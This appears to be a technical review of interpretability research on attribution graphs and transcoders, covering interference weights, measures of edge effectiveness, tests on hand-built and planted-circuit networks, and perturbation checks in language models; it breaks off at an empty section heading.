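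### A toy network with known connections

Nobody knows the correct connections in 18L, so it is hard to say how many mistakes these filters make. Olah and colleagues built a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions and trained it to reproduce its input, so the only correct connections ran from each feature to itself. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The correct connections had clearly positive weights in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

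A size threshold would work fairly well on that network, but real models are harder. In an earlier one-layer language model, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, had useful weights and apparent interference weights of similar sizes. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second network to imitate

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax - 0.1),$$

where $x$ contains 128 features, each active 30% of the time. The matrix $A$ divides the features into eight blocks of 16. Within a block, about a tenth of the entries are nonzero, with values between 0 and 1, and there are no connections between blocks. This gives about 205 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. The network has to squeeze the features through 16 dimensions:

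$$\hat{y} = \text{ReLU}(W_{up}W_{down}x + b).$$

The product $U = W_{up}W_{down}$ holds the virtual weights. All 16,384 of them depend on only 4,096 trained numbers, so in general $U$ can't match $A$ exactly, and many pairs that should be unconnected get a nonzero weight.

There are at least two ways to identify the interference in $U$. One is to subtract the ideal weight from the observed one. Another is to remove each weight and see whether the loss, the network's average error, goes up. If the ideal weight is 0.8 and the observed one is 0.5, the interference is −0.3 by the first definition, but by the second the whole weight is real if removing it raises the loss. Both methods take too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model.

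Olah and colleagues tested four measures that take less compute than ablation: the size of the weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The measures looked much more promising when judged by the total loss effect of the weights kept than by the number of real weights found, because some real weights affect the loss far more than others. The researchers describe all their results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

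Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt the second network and found much better ways to pick out the real weights. They could reproduce its behaviour reliably only by freezing $W_{down}$ rather than training it as originally described. One of their methods learns a score for every weight. At each training step it picks a random number $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. Another method, expected gradients, averages how sensitive the loss is to each weight as the weights are scaled between zero and their real values. Both far outperformed the four low-compute measures. Removing the weights with the lowest learned scores even brought the loss below that of the full network, as one would expect if those weights did harm.

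Arora and colleagues also object to ablating one weight at a time, because weights can interact. For example, two features that are always active together at a strength of 1 might have interference weights of +0.3 and −0.3 to the same output. Removing either weight leaves an error of 0.3, so both appear useful, but removing both changes nothing. Their test instead removes many weights at once and measures the resulting loss.

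### Effectiveness and helpfulness

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies the question in a real language model, the one-layer transformer described earlier. The model was trained on English text and code, and has four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term. About 18% of the 331 million virtual weights run directly from tokens to features or outputs, or from features to outputs. The other 82% involve attention, and either determine where a head attends or describe what it carries.

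In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", but none of the three main paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path ranks "Mrs" first, attention ranks "ely" first and the MLP ranks "ATION" first. "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high. The large weight from "IN" to "utions", mentioned earlier, is part of the direct path, and the other paths outweigh it.

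To measure such differences, Turner, Wu and Batson define a weight's effectiveness as the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. If $a$ lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and $p$ lists the tokens' probabilities, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, E[\text{Var}_p(a)],$$

where $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance weighted by those probabilities. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the outputs with and without the weight. The unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the model's loss. For a weight $w$ from a source with activity $s$ to a single output token $j$, the formula becomes

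$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, E[s^2 p_j(1-p_j)].$$

When the source's activity is 1, a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.0001 contributes about 0.00005 nats. A weight of 0.2 to a token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.005 nats, a hundred times as much.

For each weight into a feature, Turner, Wu and Batson recalculate the feature's activity without that weight. This detects the inhibition that TWERA misses. In the earlier "can't answer" example, the feature is inactive because its inputs are +3 and −5. Without the −5, its activity would be 3 (if the threshold is below 3), so the weight that contributes the −5 has a large effect.

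Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the predictions, but not whether it improves them. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is ablated, so a positive value means that the model does worse without it. For a weight to output token $j$, the change on one prediction is

$$\Delta \text{loss} = \log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

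With a positive weight, the first term is always negative, and only the second can offset it. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the second term is always zero for that weight, and removing the weight always lowers the loss.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether their average effect is positive. Turner, Wu and Batson computed effectiveness for every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens. Computing helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much compute, so outside their worked examples they measured it on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

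### Large weights and useful weights

For the weights from "IN" to the possible output tokens, size is a poor guide to effectiveness. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest one, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the highest. The weight to "utions" is the largest, yet it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights. Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and both are plausible continuations of a word in capitals.

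Large weights are sometimes helpful. A feature for Chinese text, for example, has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters. A feature for the ends of French and other European words, however, has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but other harmful weights stay near the top among helpful ones.

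The most misleading case is a feature that is active on newlines in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Together they never supply more than about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. Its most effective weights include negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. Attention gives newlines and whitespace similar input, and the negative weights keep the feature from activating on whitespace. A graph of the largest positive weights would contain spurious edges from positions and omit the inhibition that makes the feature selective.

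Across the whole model, the least effective weights have almost no effect on the loss, some of those in the middle are helpful and others harmful, and the most effective are helpful. In each of the six families of weights, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. An edge at the very top of the effectiveness ranking is therefore probably useful, but there is no clear cut-off below which edges are interference.

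### How many weights the model can lose

Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on a typical prediction. For comparison, the trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of random guessing. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every stage.

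The remaining 99 million weights are still about 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Cutting the graph down to 1% of its weights, which is close to the original model's parameter count, badly damages the predictions. So even when most of the virtual weights in a graph are noise, the rest can still be too numerous to read.

A perfect filter might not do much better. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of their sign. The helpful weights had about 13 times the total effect of the harmful ones. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of single ablations, so they have the weakness that Arora and colleagues point out.

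The removed weights are unimportant on text like the training text, but they can matter on other inputs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can craft inputs that activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that many small effects could then add up and activate a feature that none of them would activate alone. A graph without interference weights could therefore describe ordinary behaviour well but omit the connections that such an attack uses.

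### Larger models

The tiny model results are good reason to expect interference weights in larger models, which also represent more features than they have dimensions. The clearest examples are weights that connect tokens to output tokens. The nodes there are exact, so an imperfect transcoder can't be the cause. The unused weights in 18L are also consistent with interference.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. About 95% of the tiny model's virtual weights had some measurable effectiveness, partly because every output token always has some probability. In 18L, most of the smallest weights joined features that were never active together. A larger model might therefore be able to lose a greater share of its virtual weights, but the tiny model's results can't show how large that share is. The tiny model also has no rescaling step, which in most language models makes a virtual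 weight's effect stronger or weaker depending on what else is in the residual stream. In those models, the effect also passes through many more layers.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. With 10 million features there are 100 trillion ordered pairs, about 300,000 times the number of virtual weights in the tiny model, although about half of those pairs would run from a later layer to an earlier one. Turner, Wu and Batson say their measures don't scale well to the largest models and suggest further work on ones that need less computation, such as TWERA. They found that a version of expected attribution, adjusted to account for inhibition, gave results similar to effectiveness, so a less demanding measure may be good enough.

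They expect better nodes to help more than better filters. If the model treats many tokens alike because they belong to the same language or part of speech, a single node for the group could replace thousands of separate weights. Another approach is to limit the connections during training. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones, and its early results are moderately encouraging.

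## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody has a list of a language model's real connections, so measuring how much each weight helps the model's predictions doesn't show whether a graph of the model is correct. Researchers therefore also test their methods on networks that they built by hand or trained to follow a known program, and on networks with so few connections that they can ablate every one.

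### A transcoder that skips a step

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) has four neurons in its first layer and one in its second:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a and d are true (+1) while b and c are false (−1), then e, h and the answer, i, are all 1. If c becomes true as well, h and i both drop to 0. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so superposition does not affect what follows.

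The researchers also trained a per-layer transcoder on the 16 inputs, and it reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, as the cross-layer one had. Its second layer read only from e, f, g and h, and was active only on the four inputs for which the answer is true, like the real neuron. The per-layer transcoder's graph has the correct two steps. The cross-layer transcoder also had 32 features in its second layer, but it became a lookup table that used none of them.

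The feature that detects a true input writes the XOR results and the final answer at the same time. On the 12 false inputs, two or three features are active and their contributions to the answer cancel out. The graph therefore runs from the inputs to the answer without a second step.

A single layer can compute this function. The term ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Adding three similar terms for the remaining true cases gives the answer. One could therefore object that a one-step graph might be a fair description. The researchers reply that the actual network takes two steps, and that a transcoder is supposed to show how the network solved the task, not merely to solve it.

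The four-term, one-layer version fails on some inputs other than +1 and −1. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 and the real network outputs 1, but all four terms are 0. The trained transcoder isn't identical to this version, but it might fail in a similar way, and the test proposed earlier, which uses such inputs, could reveal that.

### Why the penalty can favour a shortcut

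Transcoder training includes a penalty that keeps most features inactive. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, it is

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\,\|W_i\|\,a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's activity, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $W_i$ joins the directions that the feature writes at every layer into one long vector. If a feature writes with strength 1 at each of $N$ layers, the length of $W_i$ is $\sqrt{N}$. Nine separate features, each writing at one layer, have a total length of 9, but one feature that writes at all nine has a length of only 3.

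The tanh function makes this reduction in penalty larger, because it levels off near 1. With $c$ equal to 2 and an activity of 1, writing at a second layer raises a feature's penalty from 0.964 to 0.993, while a separate feature for the second layer would add another 0.964. Some transcoders instead keep a fixed number of the most active features and have no penalty on length, so a feature can write at more layers without any added penalty. Training therefore favors having an already active early feature write a later result directly over activating a later feature that computes the result from intermediate steps.

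However, this argument doesn't fully explain the XOR result. The network's own five neurons would make a correct cross-layer transcoder. One of e and f is active on half of the inputs, one of g and h is active on half, and i is active on a quarter, so an average of 1.25 features would be active. The trained transcoder averaged about two, so training failed to find a sparser solution that was also correct. The toy network shows that a transcoder can omit a step, but evidence that the penalty causes this has to come from larger models.

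### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though their layers were also trained together with a combined loss. The imbalance therefore comes from writing across layers, not from a property of GPT-2's activations.

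They then drew attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using public per-layer transcoders and a public cross-layer transcoder, and measured how much of the positive edge weight in each graph came from each layer's features. Every layer contributed a similar amount with the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all the weight came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

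Both results fit the theory, but a cross-layer transcoder that merged repeated features as intended would also favour early layers. Counting features by layer therefore can't show whether the transcoder merged a repeated feature or skipped a step. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different groups, so other differences in training could contribute.

Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty after the earlier words of the MIT licence phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph shows two groups of late features behind this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form. According to this graph, the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

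The cross-layer graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify particular words or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found nothing in it corresponding to the verb-list features. From this graph, the model appears to have simply memorised the licence.

To check that the verb-list features were real, the researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Pushing the features in the negative direction made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". In a made-up licence, the same change produced words such as "publishing" and "printing". Features with such general effects shouldn't be absorbed into a feature for one memorised text.

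One reader thought the case showed only that this transcoder had missed a feature. The researchers answered that the penalty would make such misses systematic, but agreed they needed more cases.

More seriously, the per-layer graph may be the wrong one. Gemma may look up "sell" from the words of the licence, in which case the grammar step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The researchers say they can't rule this out. The steering results make it less likely, because a direction that changes verb forms in several texts is probably one the model uses. But steering tests what happens after the verb-list features, and the two graphs also disagree about what comes before them. The feature test is imperfect too, since the features stayed inactive on nine of the 20 suitable prompts.

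### Repetition and real intermediate steps

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same risk in the Copenhagen example. The cross-layer transcoder reduced a path of seven Copenhagen features to features in the first layer, which loses little if the model is just strengthening the same information. But it also hid the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features. Ameisen and colleagues call this unfaithful only to the extent that the original model has the same exchange, which the per-layer graph alone can't establish.

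The XOR researchers suggest a way to distinguish the two situations. If a layer writes in a direction largely perpendicular to a later layer's output, the earlier layer is probably computing something new that the later one transforms. Cutting the link between the layers tests this causally. The cut breaks the XOR network, but much of a feature should survive it when several layers add to that feature independently.

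They also propose changing training to penalise the writing at each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing at $N$ layers is about $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. They hadn't tested this, and an informal trial on the model Qwen 3 found little change in how active features were spread across layers, which is weak evidence against the penalty's length term being the main cause. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of separate sets of writing weights from 3,240 to about 400, but a transcoder could still skip a step within its five layers.

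### A false feature for a repeated example

A transcoder can also create spurious edges when it replaces only one layer. In Olah's absolute-value experiment, the false feature for the repeated example $p$, which has ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers set by training. The sparsity penalty explains why this feature forms. The correct solution needs three active features on $p$, one for each nonzero input, while the false feature can produce all three outputs by itself. Olah found that the product of two quantities, the frequency of $p$ and the strength of the penalty, controlled whether such features appeared.

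The Jacobian makes the error visible. This is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1, $b$ is 2 and no other feature is active on $p$. For the first three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians at $p$ are then

$$J_{network}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{transcoder}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

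The network and the transcoder give the same output on $p$. Raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 raises only the first output of the network, but all three outputs of the transcoder. The six off-diagonal 1s are spurious edges between independent inputs and outputs.

Olah's proposed repair, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the sum of squared differences between the two tables, which is 6 in this example. Computing the full tables for a large layer would be very expensive. Training can instead multiply both by a random vector $v$ and compare the results, because

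$$\|J_{network} - J_{transcoder}\|_F^2 = E_v\big[\|J_{network}v - J_{transcoder}v\|^2\big]$$

when the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Here the difference between the products is, apart from its sign, $(v_2+v_3,\ v_1+v_3,\ v_1+v_2)$. Each entry has an expected square of 2, so the total is 6, as it should be.

With this penalty, the transcoder no longer learned the false feature, although its features for the first three inputs still pointed in slightly wrong directions. Olah describes the work as very preliminary. A transcoder might exploit the penalty by using barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian a great deal but add little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable when the original network uses superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the network's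 Jacobian will contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects. A transcoder that copied all ten components would reproduce the interference as well as the mechanism.

Comparing Jacobians would also have revealed the mismatch between the XOR transcoder and the real network. On the four true inputs, the real second layer's output rises by 1 for every unit added to e, f, g or h. The cross-layer transcoder has no active features that take those values as input, so the corresponding entries in its Jacobian are zero.

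*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies this comparison to real language models. Its similarity score is 1 when two Jacobians are the same apart from scale and 0 when they are unrelated. The two tables above would score 0.58. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, a public transcoder scored only about 0.3 against the MLP it replaces. The transcoder features that closely match a single neuron of the original model scored as well on their own as the full transcoder, and the remaining features scored about 0.05.

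The same study looked briefly at two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers take this as a sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which is plausible but far from certain. A feature that correctly combined the work of neurons in several layers wouldn't closely resemble any one of them either. Olah's point about superposition also means that the ideal score is below 1 by an unknown amount.

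### Ablating every connection in a model of fly vision

Hand-built networks have a known mechanism but are very simple. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, studied a larger network, flyvis, which simulates the visual system of a fruit fly. Its roughly 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections follow a map of real fly brains, and it learned to estimate motion from video. Training set only 734 numbers within this network. Of these, 604 each control the strength of all the connections from one type of cell to another. Nobody knows the full mechanism, but with only 604 classes of connection, Dhawan could ablate each one and measure its effect:

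$$e_j = \frac{M_{clean} - M_{\setminus j}}{M_{clean}},$$

where $M_{clean}$ is the normal response and $M_{\setminus j}$ is the response without connection class $j$. He did this for two behaviours in ten separately trained copies of the network and repeated every ablation three times. One behaviour was detecting the direction of moving stripes. The other was a reversed response to stripes that swap light and dark as they move.

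Researchers can use these measurements to check faster methods that estimate the effects without doing the ablations. One such method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the output's sensitivity to a connection by the change an ablation would make to the connection's signal, so the estimate depends on what replaces that signal. For instance, a connection that always carries the same signal can rank highly if the signal is replaced with zero, but it has no effect if the signal is replaced with its average.

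The table gives the results for edge attribution patching, averaged over both behaviours and all ten copies. "Average" means the average signal on other videos, and "other behaviour" means the signal the connection carries in the other task. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates rank all 604 connections in the right order, and 0 means the estimated order is unrelated to the right one.

| Replacement in the estimate | Replacement in the ablation | Rank correlation | Correct connections in the top 20 |
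|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.893 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Average | 0.126 | 9.7 |
| Average | Average | 0.872 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Other behaviour | 0.123 | 9.6 |
| Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.788 | 11.4 |

With the wrong replacement, the ranking as a whole loses almost all its accuracy, but the mismatched estimates still find nearly half of the 20 most important connections. Even the best matched estimates find only about 13, so a graph of their top 20 would contain about seven edges that don't belong there in place of seven that do.

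Dhawan also found that one common kind of mean ablation gives misleading results. It takes the average from the same video that the network is processing, so the average still carries information about the direction of motion. With this kind of ablation, a search found small sets of connections, typically four or five, that seemed to reproduce most of the network's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. In 13 of those cases, the set contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the information about direction had come through the supposedly ablated connections.

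The leak also created a false pattern in the errors. Among the important connections that edge attribution patching missed badly, 63% were inhibitory, which suggested that the method tends to miss inhibitory connections. When the averages came from other videos, the figure fell to 50%, not much above the 43% to 46% of all important connections that are inhibitory.

Knowing the exact effect of each individual connection was not enough to reveal a working circuit. Dhawan set all connections outside a chosen set to zero and checked whether the network still gave roughly the right response to at least six of eight videos. Adding connections in order of their true individual effects took a median of 320 of the 604 to meet this standard. Adding them in the order given by edge attribution patching took all 604. Removing one connection at a time can miss connections that back each other up, as with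 the heads in GPT-2 small, so even the true individual effects capture only part of the mechanism.

Different copies of the network also relied on different parts, despite having the same wiring. In 40 of 50 copies, silencing the cells that detect motion in real flies left at most two of the eight responses intact, but two copies kept six. Dhawan also searched for small sets of cell types that preserved the tuning of those motion cells, and found such a set in 25 copies.

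In six of the copies where this search succeeded, he then tried removing connections. The added cell types had brought in between 71 and 164 connection classes, and he could remove 74% to 91% of these without failing the test. A graph that shows all connections of each important cell type would therefore include many that the test doesn't require. The sets that remained aren't unique, however, because most removal steps involved near ties.

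### Planted circuits

Another way to know the correct circuit is to choose it before building the network. An older tool, Tracr, converts a short program directly into a transformer. Most of the transformer's weights are zero and its features don't share dimensions, so a method could do well on it and still fail on an ordinary network. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, while keeping the weights closer than Tracr's to those of ordinary models.

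During training, Gupta and colleagues run the network on one input but replace a component's activity with its activity on another input. They train the network to give the output that the program predicts for that swap. A network can learn to do this while components outside the circuit still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one component does so correctly, but two others add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so the answer is always right, even after a swap in the first component. The researchers therefore also swap the components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. In the 16 main models, the circuits passed both kinds of test on all the validation data.

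They then compared five methods for finding circuits. One of the best was ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. A version of edge attribution patching that averages the sensitivity over many intermediate points came close, while the plain version did poorly. In the fly network, the plain version did better than an averaging method. It reached a rank correlation of 0.87 with average replacement, while integrated gradients, which also averages over intermediate points, reached only about 0.48. The two versions of averaging aren't identical, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a method's success on one kind of test network is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

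*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* counted spurious and hidden edges separately on the same 16 circuits. Edge attribution patching added an average of 0.85 spurious edges per circuit, and its averaging version added 0.54. The paper's own method added 0.44 without intervening on the network. It records activity and predicts each component's activity from that of earlier ones, using a regression that favours few connections. The method missed slightly more real edges than the averaging version, 1.90 per circuit compared with 1.65.

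Those tests use heads and MLPs as nodes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provide a test for graphs whose nodes are features. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time, which forces neurons to specialise. Given a short description of a neuron, an automated test predicted with 87% accuracy when it would be active, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The neurons can therefore serve as the correct features.

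Korznikov and colleagues gave a transcoder favorable settings, with exactly 8,192 features and eight active at a time. It reproduced the layer's output with an error of about 1%. Yet the cosine similarity between each neuron's writing direction and the closest one in the transcoder averaged only 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. The average includes rarely active neurons, which are presumably the hardest to recover and have little effect on the error. Still, the result shows that very accurate output doesn't guarantee accurate features, and an edge computed from a wrong direction will also be wrong.

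### From small networks to large ones

A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs. With $n$ pairs of inputs instead of two, a network that checks whether every pair differs needs $2n + 1$ neurons, while the kind of lookup table described above needs $2^n$ terms. For 20 pairs, the network needs 41 neurons and the table needs more than a million terms. The XOR researchers accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings, so a transcoder could have to learn the intermediate steps.

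But to get a low error, a transcoder for a language model only needs to cover the text it sees in training, not every possible input. Some of that text is highly repetitive, and the transcoder may have millions of features. The XOR and absolute-value experiments therefore make memorised shortcuts most plausible for common phrases and standard documents, such as software licences, but they can't show how often these shortcuts occur.

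Planted circuits have a different limitation, because each InterpBench model performs a single task and so has too few features to show superposition. Tests on such networks can't measure how often a method mistakes interference for a real connection, and the networks contain few features that occur together without affecting each other. The regression method added less than one spurious edge per planted circuit, but in GPT-2 small it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Its developers attribute this edge to sentences in which the two ideas often appear together.

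## Perturbing a model to check the connections in its graph

Researchers can test an edge by changing its source feature in the original model, running the rest of the model and checking whether the target feature changes. If the graph shows feature A contributing +2 to feature B's input, switching A off should lower that input by 2. If an edge exists only because two ideas often appear together, like the one from hunger to "-self", the target should not change. Running the same test in the replacement model would add no new information, because the graph already describes that model.

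The original model has no separate part for each feature, so researchers change the output of a whole MLP instead. If a feature has activity $a$ and writes in the direction $w$, they multiply its activity by a factor $M$ by changing the MLP's output from $y$ to

$$y' = y + (M-1)\,a\,w.$$

A factor of 0 ablates the feature and a factor of −1 reverses it. The rest of $y$ stays the same, including whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

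Ameisen and colleagues perturbed Haiku while it was adding 36 and 59. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the later features for the sum's final digit weakened, but those for its rough size changed little. This matches the graph, which has separate paths for the two. With this change, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91 rather than the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest, so the match with 9 plus 9 may be a coincidence.

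### Patching several layers

A cross-layer feature writes at several layers, and changing its output at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, but in the original model layer 3 writes its 1 only in response to layer 2. Removing the 1 at layer 2 already lowers layer 3's output to 0, so subtracting another 1 at layer 3 would give −1.

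Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching to prevent a change from having knock-on effects on MLPs within a chosen range of layers. They use the normal run to calculate the changed MLP outputs for that range, fix the outputs at those values, and let the model run freely after the last layer in the range. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range, so it includes the knock-on effects. However, it has to convert repeatedly between features and the residual stream, and the conversion errors build up.

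### Why direct edges almost always pass

Changing A and measuring B will almost always confirm a direct edge from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed during these experiments, so the path from A's output to B's input is almost linear, and they computed the edge's weight from that same path. The experiment therefore mostly repeats the calculation, and even an edge that is pure interference would pass. They note that agreement is guaranteed if the patched range ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream.

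The knock-on effects of a perturbation are a real test of the graph's connections. Suppose the graph shows A activating B and B activating C. B is a feature of the transcoder, so a fall in B doesn't by itself lower C in the original model. The original model's MLP receives the perturbed residual stream, and its neurons determine what it writes next. C falls as predicted only if those neurons do roughly what B does in the transcoder.

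The range of layers patched can determine whether the test finds an error. In the XOR network, the cross-layer transcoder's features write at both layers. Patching both layers would remove the answer directly, so the graph's shortcut would seem correct. Patching only the first layer would expose the mistake, as cutting the link between the layers does. These predictions follow from the network's equations, not from a published experiment.

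### Choosing the layers and the strength

For their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tried patching different ranges of layers and usually reported the range with the largest effect. The effect is expected to vary with the range. In the "DAG" example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through later features at layer 13 and beyond, so a patched range that extends past those layers blocks the effects the experiment is meant to detect. But choosing the largest effect also makes it easier to confirm a weak or mistaken edge.

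The effect also depends on the strength of the change. Reversing the single feature that promotes an A as the second letter of the acronym had little effect on the answer, but using a factor of −5 visibly changed it. Ameisen and colleagues often need such large factors to change an output, perhaps because each experiment captures only part of the mechanism. They describe their choice of factors as ad hoc.

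Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to compare strengths. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact they assert. If a component's activity is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with an average of $m$, then setting it to $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}.$$

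A dose of 1 leaves the activity unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's value. Suppose the activity is 8 and the partner's is 2. Setting the activity to zero is then a dose of about −1.7, so this ablation changes the activity more than the swap does. Reversing the activity to −8 is a dose of about −4.3.

Between −1 and 1, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses, and these explained 65% to 91% of the variation at held-out doses, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so effects at very strong doses are a poor measure of how much an edge matters at normal levels of activity.

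The interventions on images in *DifFRACT* use factors from −15 to −80. One targets a feature that makes objects red and can override a request for a white stop sign. Suppressing this feature and three others chosen from its graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images. When the three others were instead chosen by how often they were active together with the red feature, the figure was 76.7%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. Strong steering can produce the intended result even when researchers choose features without information about edges.

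### Agreement in the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 18L. For 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph across three layers, starting with its own. They compared the proportional change in each later feature's activity with the ablated feature's influence on it, summed over all paths in the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72. In the scatter plots for three prompts, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

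This is good evidence that influence scores are informative, but the test can miss some errors. Influence scores have no sign, so the test can't detect an edge that should be negative instead of positive. It also divides by each feature's original activity, which excludes initially inactive features, including the suppressed features that attribution graphs already miss.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared their whole responses. They subtracted each model's normal activations to isolate the effect of the change. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even if the replacement model's effect were rescaled to fit as well as possible, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would leave 36% of the squared effect unexplained, because $1 - 0.8^2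 = 0.36$.

Agreement then declined with every further layer. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, but its size could become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens because the local replacement model holds the rescaling factors fixed, while the original model recalculates them. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, so the cross-layer design alone doesn't explain the decline. A long path in a graph is therefore less reliable than a short one, and the output may be many layers away.

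Part of the error occurs within a single layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested six transcoders for Gemma 3 models using Jacobians, which describe how an output responds to very small changes in the input. In late layers, the transcoders' similarity to the original MLP was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a simplified MLP that keeps only its most active neurons.

### Image generators and long conversations

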